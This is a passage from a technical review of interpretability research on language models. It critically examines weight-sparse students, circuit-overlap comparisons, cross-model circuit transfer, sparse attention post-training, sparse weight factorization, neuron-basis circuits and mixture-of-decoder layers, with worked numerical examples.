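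This is better evidence about the sparse model than the ablation tests are. Drori's nonsense task showed that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do, but such a circuit would be unlikely to predict how the full model fails on new kinds of input. Gao and colleagues left layer 3's attention out of their description, although it also writes to the nesting channel, because it mostly amplifies layer 2. When they replaced its output with a multiple of layer 2's, the model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero.

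Gao and colleagues then tried the long lists on dense models of similar capability that they had not coupled to the sparse model, and found that the attack worked there too. They conclude that it is not specific to weight-sparse models. The version of the paper that OpenAI released on 13 November 2025 does not include this claim. A later version does, but it gives no figures for the dense models and does not mention trying the misleading comment on them.

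If dense models also average over the text, this result is impressive, because studying a sparse model revealed a weakness in models that are much harder to interpret. But a small dense model might fail on long nested lists for other reasons. Most long lists in the training code may be flat, and a model that has learned this would favour `]` however it computes nesting depth. A head that attends to the outermost bracket could also fail to locate it as the distance grows.

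These explanations make different predictions. If the model averages over the whole text, 20 irrelevant tokens placed before the list should do as much harm as 20 extra tokens inside it, and a stray bracket in a comment should partly undo the harm. If long lists are simply more often flat, text before the list should matter little. Running these variants on the dense models would take little compute, and a match on all of them would be hard to explain without a shared mechanism.

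### Which tokens are hard to predict

Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of separately trained sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The losses of a sparse and a dense model were strongly correlated across tokens, about as strongly as those of two dense models that differed only in their random seed.

They cite this as "some evidence" that the two kinds of model have analogous circuits, but it is weak evidence. Much of the variation in loss comes from the text. After `for i in range(10)`, any competent model predicts a colon, and no model can reliably predict what a programmer will call a new function. Two models with nothing in common internally would have similar losses on tokens like these. The pair of dense models shows how high the correlation could reasonably be, but nothing shows how low it would be for models that work differently. A recurrent network, or a table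 of how often short sequences of tokens occur, could provide that comparison. If either had a similar loss and correlated almost as well with the dense transformer, the reported correlation would be little evidence of analogous circuits.

The measure also depends only on the probability of the correct token. Two models can both give that token a probability of 0.3 and spread the other 0.7 over entirely different tokens. The KL terms in bridge training compare whole distributions, which is a stricter test of output agreement.

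### Comparing circuits component by component

A more direct approach is to extract a circuit from each model and count the parts they share. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) does this for transformers that predict steps in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. In one simple task, the model receives proofs of p and of q and has to output the command that proves "p and q". In one composed task, it has to prove "p and q, or r" without a proof of r, so it must choose the left side of the "or" and then prove "p and q" as before. There are four simple tasks and five composed ones, all with randomized names and irrelevant extra premises.

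Sheng and Fu's models have the same shape as most of Gao and colleagues', with about 416 million weights, and use the same rule of keeping the largest weights. They trained each model separately, with no teacher and nothing to align one model with another. They mainly compare a dense model with one that has 75% of its weights set to zero. The sparse model still has about 104 million nonzero weights, roughly 250 times as many as Gao and colleagues' sparsest model of this size, so it may be organized much more like a dense model than theirs are.

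Sheng and Fu listed the ten highest-scoring items in each model's circuit and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share three items have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18.

| What the lists contain | Overlap on steps both models got right | Overlap on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
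| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Attention heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The overlap in connections is indistinguishable from the random baseline. The overlap in attention heads is high, but mostly because of how the ranking breaks ties. Sheng and Fu rank heads by the number of selected connections that pass through them, and many heads have equal counts. Suppose two heads clearly lead in each model and all the others tie. If the ranking breaks ties by head number, the same eight low-numbered heads fill the rest of both lists. The lists then share eight of their twelve distinct heads, an overlap of 0.67, even if the two circuits have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap nearly vanished.

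They also scored individual weights with a method that produced no ties at the cutoff. With these scores, the overlap in heads was 0.0059, versus 0.0053 for random choice, and the models shared none of their top-ranked weights. The scores did identify weights that matter, since ablating the top-ranked ones raised the loss more than ablating matched random ones in 16 of 18 cases.

Still, this doesn't show that the two models work differently. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so separately trained models could run identical algorithms and share no more heads than chance would produce. The connection groups avoid this problem because they record only the layer, the types of component and whether the simple tasks also use those connections. Low overlap between groups is more informative, but one model might do in layer 3 what the other does in layer 4. The measure is also poor at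 telling real overlap from chance within a single model. Two extractions from the same trained model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but for the 75% sparse model a random baseline gave 0.75 to 0.77. At other levels of sparsity, the connections of sparse and dense models overlapped somewhat more than the baseline on the steps that both got right.

Sheng and Fu also describe one composed proof on which the dense and sparse models follow the same broad path with different components. In both models, a few attention channels select earlier tokens, the head copies information from them, and later MLPs raise the scores of the right commands. This description would fit many transformers on many tasks, so it is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

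A bridged student avoids the numbering problem because its encoders and decoders learn which directions in one network correspond to which in the other. Sheng and Fu's paper uses "bridge" in an unrelated sense, for the components of a composed proof's circuit that do not appear in the circuits for its simple parts. The main lesson from their result is that a claim that a student and its teacher share a circuit needs a random baseline and a stated rule for ties, and that a list of shared components is poor support for it.

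### Mapping a small model's circuit onto a larger one

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn the correspondence between two models instead of matching components by position. They study whether a circuit found in one transformer can identify the important parts of another. Gao and colleagues need such transfer to work if people are to learn about frontier models from smaller, readable ones. The study uses dense models of different sizes, so its results are not direct evidence about sparse students.

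The method starts with a row of numbers s that scores how much each attention head and MLP block in the small model matters for a task. A learned matrix W converts it into scores for the large model:

ŝ = sW, and mⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ŝⱼ))

For Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, s has 528 entries and ŝ has 700, so W contains about 370,000 numbers. The large model then runs on a corrupted prompt, which keeps the form of the original but changes the information that determines the answer. Each component j outputs a mixture of its activations on the two prompts:

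mⱼ × (activation on the original) + (1 − mⱼ) × (activation on the corrupted prompt)

Training adjusts W to keep the large model's output close, in KL divergence, to its output on the original prompt, while a penalty keeps the average mⱼ small. The components in the resulting circuit should be enough to restore the right answer.

Shao and colleagues compare these circuits with ones they find by attribution, which estimates each component's importance directly in the large model. A circuit's score is the share of the model's performance that it recovers, averaged over circuits of increasing size. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the full model. Shao and colleagues report results as a percentage of the score for direct attribution. But an untrained, random W already scores about 0.25, so the last column below counts only the improvement over that baseline. The figures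 are for multiple-choice questions.

| Small model → large model | Random W | Trained W | Direct attribution | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | about 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
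| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The transfer works well for only one pair, where the baseline is weak. That baseline, direct attribution on the 3-billion-weight Llama model, has an average score of 0.38 over six tasks and no more than 0.26 on the two arithmetic ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results on smaller models, so the small model's scores can be a better guide to the large model than the large model's own. For the other pairs, direct attribution works much better, and the learned map recovers at most about a third of direct attribution's advantage over chance.

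The controls show that the small model contributes something. On the same questions for the 1B → 3B pair, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.27 when Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores, and to 0.30 when they shuffled the columns of W. A map that paired components at similar depths did no better than a random one. But W was trained on the large model's behaviour, so it may have learned which of the large model's components are useful on most tasks. Giving the map the small model's scores for a different task would test this. If the circuit worked nearly as well, the map would be supplying most of the information.

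Shao and colleagues also replaced W with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated correspondences. For the 1B → 3B pair, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks used to train the map, but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on new ones. Similarly, a more flexible encoder or decoder in a bridge might lower the training losses without bringing the student's mechanisms any closer to the teacher's.

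## Making the trained network itself sparse

Gao and colleagues' bridged student starts from random weights, and only the bridges tie it to its teacher. Another option is to start from the teacher and change it until some part of it becomes easier to interpret. The altered network keeps the teacher's layers, attention heads and residual stream, so each of its heads corresponds to one in the original, although the change may have altered what that head does. Starting from the teacher also avoids most of the compute needed to train a weight-sparse model from scratch.

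### Closing links between tokens

In an ordinary attention head, the softmax gives every earlier token a nonzero share of the attention. On a 500-token text, a head can therefore mix up to 500 values, and anyone tracing its output has to decide which to ignore. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) continue training an existing model so that most of these links between tokens, which they call attention edges, are removed completely. An attention edge joins two tokens in a particular text, whereas the edges of a weight-sparse circuit are weights and stay the same for every text.

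Each link gets a gate, which is open or closed at random. For the query q of token i and the key k and value v of an earlier token j,

gateᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

output at token i = Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ × shareᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and shareᵢⱼ is the usual softmax share, computed from qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the dimension of a key vector. In GPT-2, d is 64, so the head divides each score by 8 before the softmax. Three earlier tokens with invented scores of 8, 0 and −8 give the following.

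| Score q · k | Share of attention | Probability that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.9997 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| −8 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

The softmax alone would let the third token contribute 9% of the mixture, but its gate almost never opens. The expected number of open links is the sum of the last column, 1.5. Although each gate is either open or closed, training can lower this number smoothly by changing the queries and keys. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so they add no weights and training can start from the original ones. Some gates that should be open start closed, but Draye and colleagues found that the models recover within a small number of training steps.

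They then minimize the expected number of open links, summed over layers, on the condition that the model's next-token loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, training minimizes

(expected number of open links) + λ · (loss − τ)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and the model concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and more links close. At any moment, closing a link pays off if it raises the loss by less than 1/λ. This reverses the approach of Gao and colleagues, who fix the number of nonzero weights in advance and accept whatever loss results.

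Draye and colleagues also add a KL term that keeps the altered model's predictions close to the original's, so the altered model is technically also a student that starts as a copy of its teacher.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per training text | Loss before | Target | Loss after | Links open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

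Draye and colleagues say this retains the original loss, but both target losses are slightly higher than the original. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token falls by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. The altered OLMo scored about as well as the original on a range of benchmarks.

Few links remain. A 64-token text contains 2,080 pairs in which a token can look at itself or an earlier token. If the percentages refer to such pairs, a GPT-2 head opens on average fewer than five links per text, and an OLMo head opens about one per token. The short length of the texts matters because GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, and Draye and colleagues say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention deserve further study.

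The OLMo experiment used LoRA, a form of further training that takes less compute because it adds a low-rank change to the weight matrices instead of updating every entry. The altered model's weights are still dense. The method shows which tokens a head reads from, but each open link between tokens still carries a whole vector of values that somebody has to interpret.

### Smaller circuits in a changed model

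To find circuits, Draye and colleagues applied activation patching to one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the correct answer, then kept the top heads until these accounted for 90% of the preference. They set the outputs of the other heads to zero or to their averages, and for each model reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

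In one task, the model sees a string of letters followed by most of the same string and has to supply the missing letter. The original GPT-2 needs 61 heads, and the sparsified one needs 9. Those nine follow a familiar pattern, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance and copies what comes next. On several other tasks, such as copying a person's name from the start of a sentence and predicting an argument name in a Python function's documentation, the sparsified models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

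The reduction in links is less impressive than it looks, because the circuits shrank by a smaller factor than the models did. The models kept only 0.22% or 0.44% of their links, a reduction of about 450 or 230 times. *Sparse but Not Simpler* raised the same issue about weights in image classifiers. Head counts are better evidence because the altered model has as many heads as before, though a head with no open links on a given prompt drops out automatically. The search method is less of a worry because it ranks heads one at a time and never looks for combinations of ablations that happen to give the right answer. This leaves much less room for false circuits than the learned masks that produced Drori's nonsense circuit.

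In a second experiment, Draye and colleagues used transcoders to examine how concepts affect each other across tokens. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input while using only a few of its hidden features at a time. These features then serve as circuit nodes in place of the MLP's own neurons. The team trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers, for both the original and the altered GPT-2. They then computed how strongly each feature influences each later one and which heads carry the influence. Accounting for 90% of an influence took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the altered model. The calculation took several minutes per graph instead of several hours, because closed links have exactly zero effect and the program can skip them.

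For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the prediction "small". Their keys responded to features for "opposite" and for "large". In the original model, the same share of the influence was spread across more than forty heads.

This gain in readability applies only to the altered model, as an example in Draye and colleagues' introduction shows. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on links, and both add correctly. The penalized network first attends to the pair of digits it has to add, then attends to the carry only when there is one. The other network spreads information over all the tokens, so reading the penalized one would not show how that network adds.

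Those two networks were trained separately, whereas the altered GPT-2 and OLMo start from their originals, which should keep them closer, though how much closer is uncertain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the 2025 paper on the same kind of training, found only a limited match between the attention patterns before and after. The more than forty heads in the original may include the five that remain plus many redundant ones, or the further training may have moved the task to heads that did little of it before. Since both models have the same heads and channels, one could test this without a bridge by ablating the five heads in the original model at the same tokens. If that removes much of its preference for "small", the original already contained the altered model's circuit.

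### Splitting a weight matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original by leaving its function almost unchanged. They take a dense weight matrix W and look for two sparse matrices, A and B, whose product is approximately W. If h is the row of activations that enters the matrix, then

hW ≈ hAB = Σᵢ zᵢ(h) · Bᵢ, where zᵢ(h) = h · Aᵢ

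Aᵢ is column i of A, and Bᵢ is row i of B. Each i corresponds to a bottleneck unit that computes a weighted sum of a few input channels, using the weights in Aᵢ, and writes the result to a few output channels, using the weights in Bᵢ. The unit is linear, so the neurons on either side of the matrix work as before.

The product of two sparse matrices can be dense because each unit contributes to many entries of W at once. A unit that reads 10 channels and writes to 10 others covers 100 entries with 20 weights. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that leads into an MLP has 768 × 3,072, or about 2.4 million, entries. If A and B together may have a tenth as many nonzero weights and there are 3,072 units, each unit has about 77 weights on average. The singular value decomposition, the standard exact factorization, instead gives components that each connect to all 768 inputs and all 3,072 outputs. A method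 called NaNA, also from 2026, uses these components directly. Yan and colleagues object that keeping only a few of them still leaves many connections.

The product can't match W perfectly with so few entries, so the method has to choose where to be wrong. The obvious measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and AB. Yan and colleagues instead minimize the error on activations that actually occur,

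average over h of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

This equals the trace of (W − AB)ᵀ G (W − AB), where G is the average of hᵀh over a sample of text. The diagonal of G contains each input channel's average squared activation, so errors on channels with larger values count for more. Suppose two uncorrelated input channels each have an error in one weight, and the limit K allows the method to fix only one of them.

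| Input channel | Typical activation | Error in the weight | Squared error in the weight | Squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Comparing outputs fixes channel 2, whereas comparing weights would fix channel 1, which hardly affects anything. If no text is available, the method can set G to the identity matrix and compare weights instead. Yan and colleagues suggest that this would let researchers analyse a network at every training step.

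Finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The solver, which comes from earlier work on model compression, approximates it by holding B fixed while it improves A, then holding A fixed while it improves B, and so on. Each improvement repeats three steps:

1. Solve an ordinary least-squares problem, with a penalty for straying from the current sparse version of the factor. The solution is dense.
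2. Keep the largest entries of the solution, up to that factor's share of K, and set the rest to zero.
3. Update a running record of how far the dense and sparse versions disagree, which pulls the next least-squares solution towards the sparse one.

At the end, the solver fixes which entries are nonzero, keeps A unchanged, and recalculates the nonzero entries of B to fit the activations as well as possible.

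### Bottleneck units as circuit nodes

The output of AB is a sum with one term per unit, so changing one unit's activation doesn't change the other terms. Yan and colleagues rank the units by a gradient-based estimate of how much each contributes to a task, and take the top k as a candidate circuit. They test sufficiency and necessity by mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues do, but average each unit's activation over the task's examples. They rank the units on one set of examples and measure both properties on another.

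A researcher could also run such a test on the original network without replacing the matrix. Ablating unit i changes the output of AB by (μᵢ − zᵢ(h)) · Bᵢ, where μᵢ is the unit's average. This vector depends only on the original network's activations and the unit's own weights, so the researcher can add it directly to the output of W. The dense model then computes everything else as usual, including whatever part of W the sparse factors miss. In a bridged model, translating a change in the student's channels into a change in the dense model requires a learned decoder.

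It is less clear that the units are parts of the network in any deeper sense. Many pairs of sparse factors may approximate W about equally well, and the solver returns one of them. It would help to run the solver twice, dividing K differently between A and B, and check whether the important units appear both times. If they don't, a label on a unit describes that factorization and gives little information about the network.

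### Comparison with trained replacements

Yan and colleagues compare their method with transcoders, sparse pretraining and parameter decomposition. Parameter decomposition expresses a network's weights as a sum of simple components, trained so that few are needed on any one input. Each component is typically a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Researchers at Goodfire developed parameter decomposition further in a June 2025 paper, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. The version in this comparison, VPD, also trains a selector that picks the relevant components for each input.

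| Method | What it optimizes | Unit that serves as a node | What is sparse | Text it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Two factors of an existing matrix | Bottleneck unit | Weights of the factors | None, or a small sample |
| Transcoder | A substitute for an MLP | Hidden feature | Activations | Enough to train the substitute |
| VPD | Components and a selector | Rank-one component | Components in use on one input | Enough to train both |
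| Sparse pretraining | A whole new model | Channel of that model | Weights | The full pretraining text |

The main experiments replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They measured fidelity by how much the replacement raised the model's next-token loss on new text, and compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. Sparse Weight Decomposition matched the fidelity of the transcoders and the other strong baselines using less than 1% as much text. This makes sense because the method starts with the full matrix W and needs text only to learn which input directions matter, while a transcoder has to learn the MLP's function from examples.

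At equal fidelity, the method also typically reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer active edges and fewer selected units, on four kinds of task such as predicting a year later than one already mentioned. The edge count favours the method by design, because a transcoder feature in GPT-2 Small normally reads and writes all 768 channels of the residual stream. That makes 1,536 edges, about 20 times as many as a bottleneck unit with 77, so the count of selected units is the fairer comparison. Part of the advantage comes from the sparse wiring, since control runs with exact but dense factorizations lacked that advantage.

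Two other features of the comparison make it hard to judge how much better the method is. A transcoder replaces a whole MLP, including its nonlinear function, while the new method replaces one matrix inside it. The original VPD also didn't reach the required fidelity on single matrices, so the circuit comparison used a variant that Yan and colleagues adapted to reproduce the matrix's output.

The single-matrix experiments also show little about how a 27-billion-weight model carries out a task. A sufficient circuit in this setting is a set of units from one matrix that can replace the whole matrix while every other layer runs in full. A full explanation, like that of the string-closing circuit, spans several layers.

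Making the trained network itself sparse requires replacing the whole model, which Yan and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. Its 12 layers each have four weight matrices, two in the attention block and two in the MLP, for a total of 48. When all 48 are approximations, each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it and adds an error of its own. To correct for this, they kept the pattern of nonzero entries and trained the remaining values to lower the next-token loss, without changing the model's other weights. With this extra step, they report that the method still works and still typically needs fewer active edges than the trained alternatives, which in this experiment include a weight-sparse model trained from scratch.

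However, the extra training weakens the replacement's link to the original. Before it, each pair of factors approximates a particular matrix, and the approximation error can be measured. Afterwards, only the pairs' combined output matters, so layer 7 may compensate for an error in layer 3. The replacement is also trained to predict the text rather than match the original model's predictions, so correcting the original's mistakes lowers its loss. A KL term like the one Draye and colleagues use would discourage such corrections.

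### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute an assumption shared by all of these methods, that the neurons of a dense network are a poor place to look for circuits. They argue that earlier studies found large neuron circuits mainly because of two technical choices.

Circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights, were about 100 times smaller when measured using the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output. The MLP writes that output to the residual stream, whose channels have no fixed meaning.

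The other was the method of estimating a neuron's importance. The usual one, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts, and it is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes each nonlinear step at the value it takes on the given input. For example, the attention shares become constants. The network is then linear for that input, and one backward pass gives the importance of every neuron:

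importance = (activation on the prompt − activation on the paired prompt) × gradient

Their main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Harder versions put other words in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Let m be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb. The faithfulness of a circuit is

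(m for the circuit − m with all neurons ablated) / (m for the full model − m with all neurons ablated)

If the full model has a difference of 4, ablating every neuron leaves 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.65, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.9. In the reverse test, which ablates the circuit, the ideal result is 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to ideal on both tests and did about as well as circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features. These neurons are a tiny fraction of the candidates, because the model has about 459,000 neurons and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at every token. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave similar results.

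They also studied a question that requires finding the state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. Earlier researchers had needed cross-layer transcoders to find a comparable circuit. This circuit consists of the teacher's own neurons, so there is no replacement model that might be unfaithful to the teacher.

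The result is narrower than its title suggests. The subject-verb test compares prompts that differ in one respect, so a neuron that behaves the same on both scores zero, however essential it is to understanding the sentence. The method also ablates only MLP neurons and leaves the attention blocks running as usual, so the circuit doesn't explain how the subject's number reaches the verb. And 200 neurons are still a lot for a person to understand. Gao and colleagues' string circuit has 12 nodes, each with a description, although it does a simpler task.

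The most important difference is in how the neurons are connected. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B reads from and writes to 4,096 channels through dense weights, so in principle it can affect every neuron in later layers. Arora and colleagues estimate the strength of these effects, but each estimate holds for only one input because they freeze the nonlinear steps at that input's values. In a weight-sparse student, each connection is a single weight that is the same for every input, so a reader can list all of a neuron's connections without choosing a prompt.

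### The claim that neurons are already clean

A small circuit of neurons is only readable if people can tell what the neurons represent. In the 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that they usually can. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view by co-authoring a well-known 2020 paper on circuits in image models and starting a 2023 OpenAI project to label neurons automatically.

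The essay revisits a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers have long cited it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a unit. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

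For language models, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and grows related branches. In one example from Cammarata's essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron seemed to respond to both the letters "pr" and random-looking strings in web addresses, until Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words in them. On this view, superposition is not the main reason neurons look confusing, and the case for building readable students is much weaker.

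| Model | Method | Share with one main meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI project, 2023 | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | Cammarata with current AI tools, 2026 | about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B | Cammarata's preliminary audit, 2026 | about 90% of neuron poles |

In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of the poles have two related meanings, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

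Mowshowitz warns against reading the first and last rows as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they involve different models and standards. The two GPT-2 XL rows concern the same network, but the tools and the standard for "one main meaning" changed between them. Sampling error is small by comparison, since the 70% comes from a sample of 500 and is accurate to about four points either way.

The Qwen figure also looks better because the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative ends, or poles, separately. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles, even though every weight leaving it affects how the network handles both concepts. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons are clean at both.

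Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mix concepts. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as saying that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The neuron for "iy" illustrates the problem. The story of how it grew is plausible, but someone told only that it detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". With enough ingenuity, a person can find a theme in almost any list of examples after seeing them.

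Nanda also worries about completeness, because researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being sure that nothing is missing. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could have an entirely different role when a neuron for socks is also active. Interpretability researchers generally reacted more calmly than others. Evžen Wybitul, an interpretability researcher, wrote that people outside the field were hailing a breakthrough, while specialists, including Leo Gao, the weight-sparse transformer paper's first author, thought the work was fine.

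Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. The most useful result for that paper would be a test of the audit's neuron descriptions for Qwen3-32B on new text, like the test Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used for single weights. It would show whether the 90% reflects how well people understand the neurons or how easily they can think of labels for them.

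## Students built from separate modules

The methods described so far make single weights, neurons or attention links easier to interpret. A modular student is built from larger units, each a small network or a logical rule. A learned switch selects the few modules that run on a given input, so a person has to examine only those modules to follow a prediction.

A student's modules may not match parts of the teacher. Suppose a dense MLP processes months and surnames with the same 500 neurons. A student may still learn one module for months and another for surnames, because dividing the inputs this way makes each module's job simpler. The modules then match two classes of input, but no separate parts of the teacher. A module corresponds to a part of the teacher only if switching off that part has the same effect as switching off the module.

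### Replacing one MLP with thousands of experts

The output of a transcoder, the sparse substitute for an MLP described earlier, is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active feature. With 32 active features, the output for a token combines only 32 directions, while GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is why transcoders with few active features copy the original MLP poorly. Their alternative, Mixture of Decoders (MxD), switches whole linear layers, called experts, on and off.

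Let x be the token's vector as it enters the MLP. The replacement computes

z = φ(Eᵀx), a = TopK(Gᵀx), y ≈ Σₙ aₙ (Wₙᵀz)

E is a learned weight matrix, φ is the nonlinear function, and z is the dense vector of hidden activations, with as many neurons as the teacher's MLP. G is the gate, which computes a strength for each expert, and TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Wₙ is the output matrix of expert n.

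Storing a separate matrix for every expert would be impractical. In GPT-2 Small, each Wₙ would have about 2.4 million entries. For the 21,490 experts that Oldfield and colleagues use, this comes to 51 billion numbers, about 400 times as many as the whole of GPT-2 Small contains. They therefore give all the experts one shared matrix D, and give each expert only a row cₙ with one scale factor per output channel:

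Wₙ = D · diag(cₙ)

Here diag(cₙ) is a matrix with the scale factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so expert n multiplies each column of D by its own factor. With N experts, H hidden neurons and O output channels, the number of stored values falls from N·H·O to O·(N + H), or about 19 million. Including the gate and E, the layer has 37.7 million weights, as many as the transcoder that Oldfield and colleagues compare it with. The layer never has to construct the separate matrices, because the sum simplifies to

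y ≈ (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where C contains the rows cₙ and ∗ multiplies two vectors channel by channel. Suppose there are three output channels, Dᵀz is (2, −1, 4), and two experts are active. One has strength 1 and factors (1, 1, 0.5), and the other has strength 0.5 and factors (−1, 2, 1). The combined factors are (0.5, 2, 1), so the output is (1, −2, 4).

If none of an expert's scale factors is zero, its matrix has the same rank as D, so its outputs can span as many dimensions as D's outputs can. In the trained layers, the experts had about 99% of the maximum possible rank. A few active experts can therefore produce outputs that a few transcoder features cannot.

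This flexibility makes an expert hard to interpret. Each expert is a list of 768 scale factors for residual-stream channels that have no fixed meaning, and it acts on 3,072 dense neurons shared by all experts. A person can find out which tokens activate an expert, but it isn't clear from its weights what it does to them.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, each on 480 million tokens of web text. They trained each layer to match the output of the teacher's frozen MLP. At every value of K, replacing the MLP with an MxD layer hurt next-token prediction less than replacing it with a transcoder. At the smallest values of K, the MxD layer's reconstruction error was up to ten times lower.

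They also compared the altered models' text. Pythia-410m with one MxD layer began its continuation exactly as the original model did in seven of eight published examples, compared with three for a transcoder. For GPT-2 Small, the counts were four and zero. This is a demanding test because small errors accumulate as a model writes, but it also shows that even a good replacement for one layer can change what the model writes within a few words.

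Two further experiments suggest that much of the accuracy advantage comes from the dense hidden layer, which people cannot easily interpret. When Oldfield and colleagues gave the experts low-rank matrices, the model's loss rose but was still far lower than with transcoders. When they replaced an MLP in Llama-3.2-3B with a layer whose hidden neurons had the same form as the teacher's, the error was almost ten times lower than with other kinds of neuron.

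Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the experts represent recognizable concepts by looking for single experts that could classify texts, for instance by news topic, programming language or sentiment. On 24 such tasks, the best experts did about as well as the best transcoder features. On ten tasks about people, such as predicting someone's occupation from their surname, they did slightly worse on average. The researchers also multiplied an expert's output by 100 and added it to the model's activations while the model continued the phrase "Let's talk about". Two language models rated sets of ten continuations for fluency and a common theme. The scores for 100 experts were similar to those for transcoder features.

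The steering test shows that the teacher's later layers respond consistently to an expert's output, but not that any part of the teacher's own MLP produces that output. Switching off expert n removes the vector aₙWₙᵀz from the replacement's output. If the expert corresponds to part of the teacher, some fixed set of the teacher's neurons should contribute roughly that vector whenever the expert is active. None of the experiments tests whether such a set exists.

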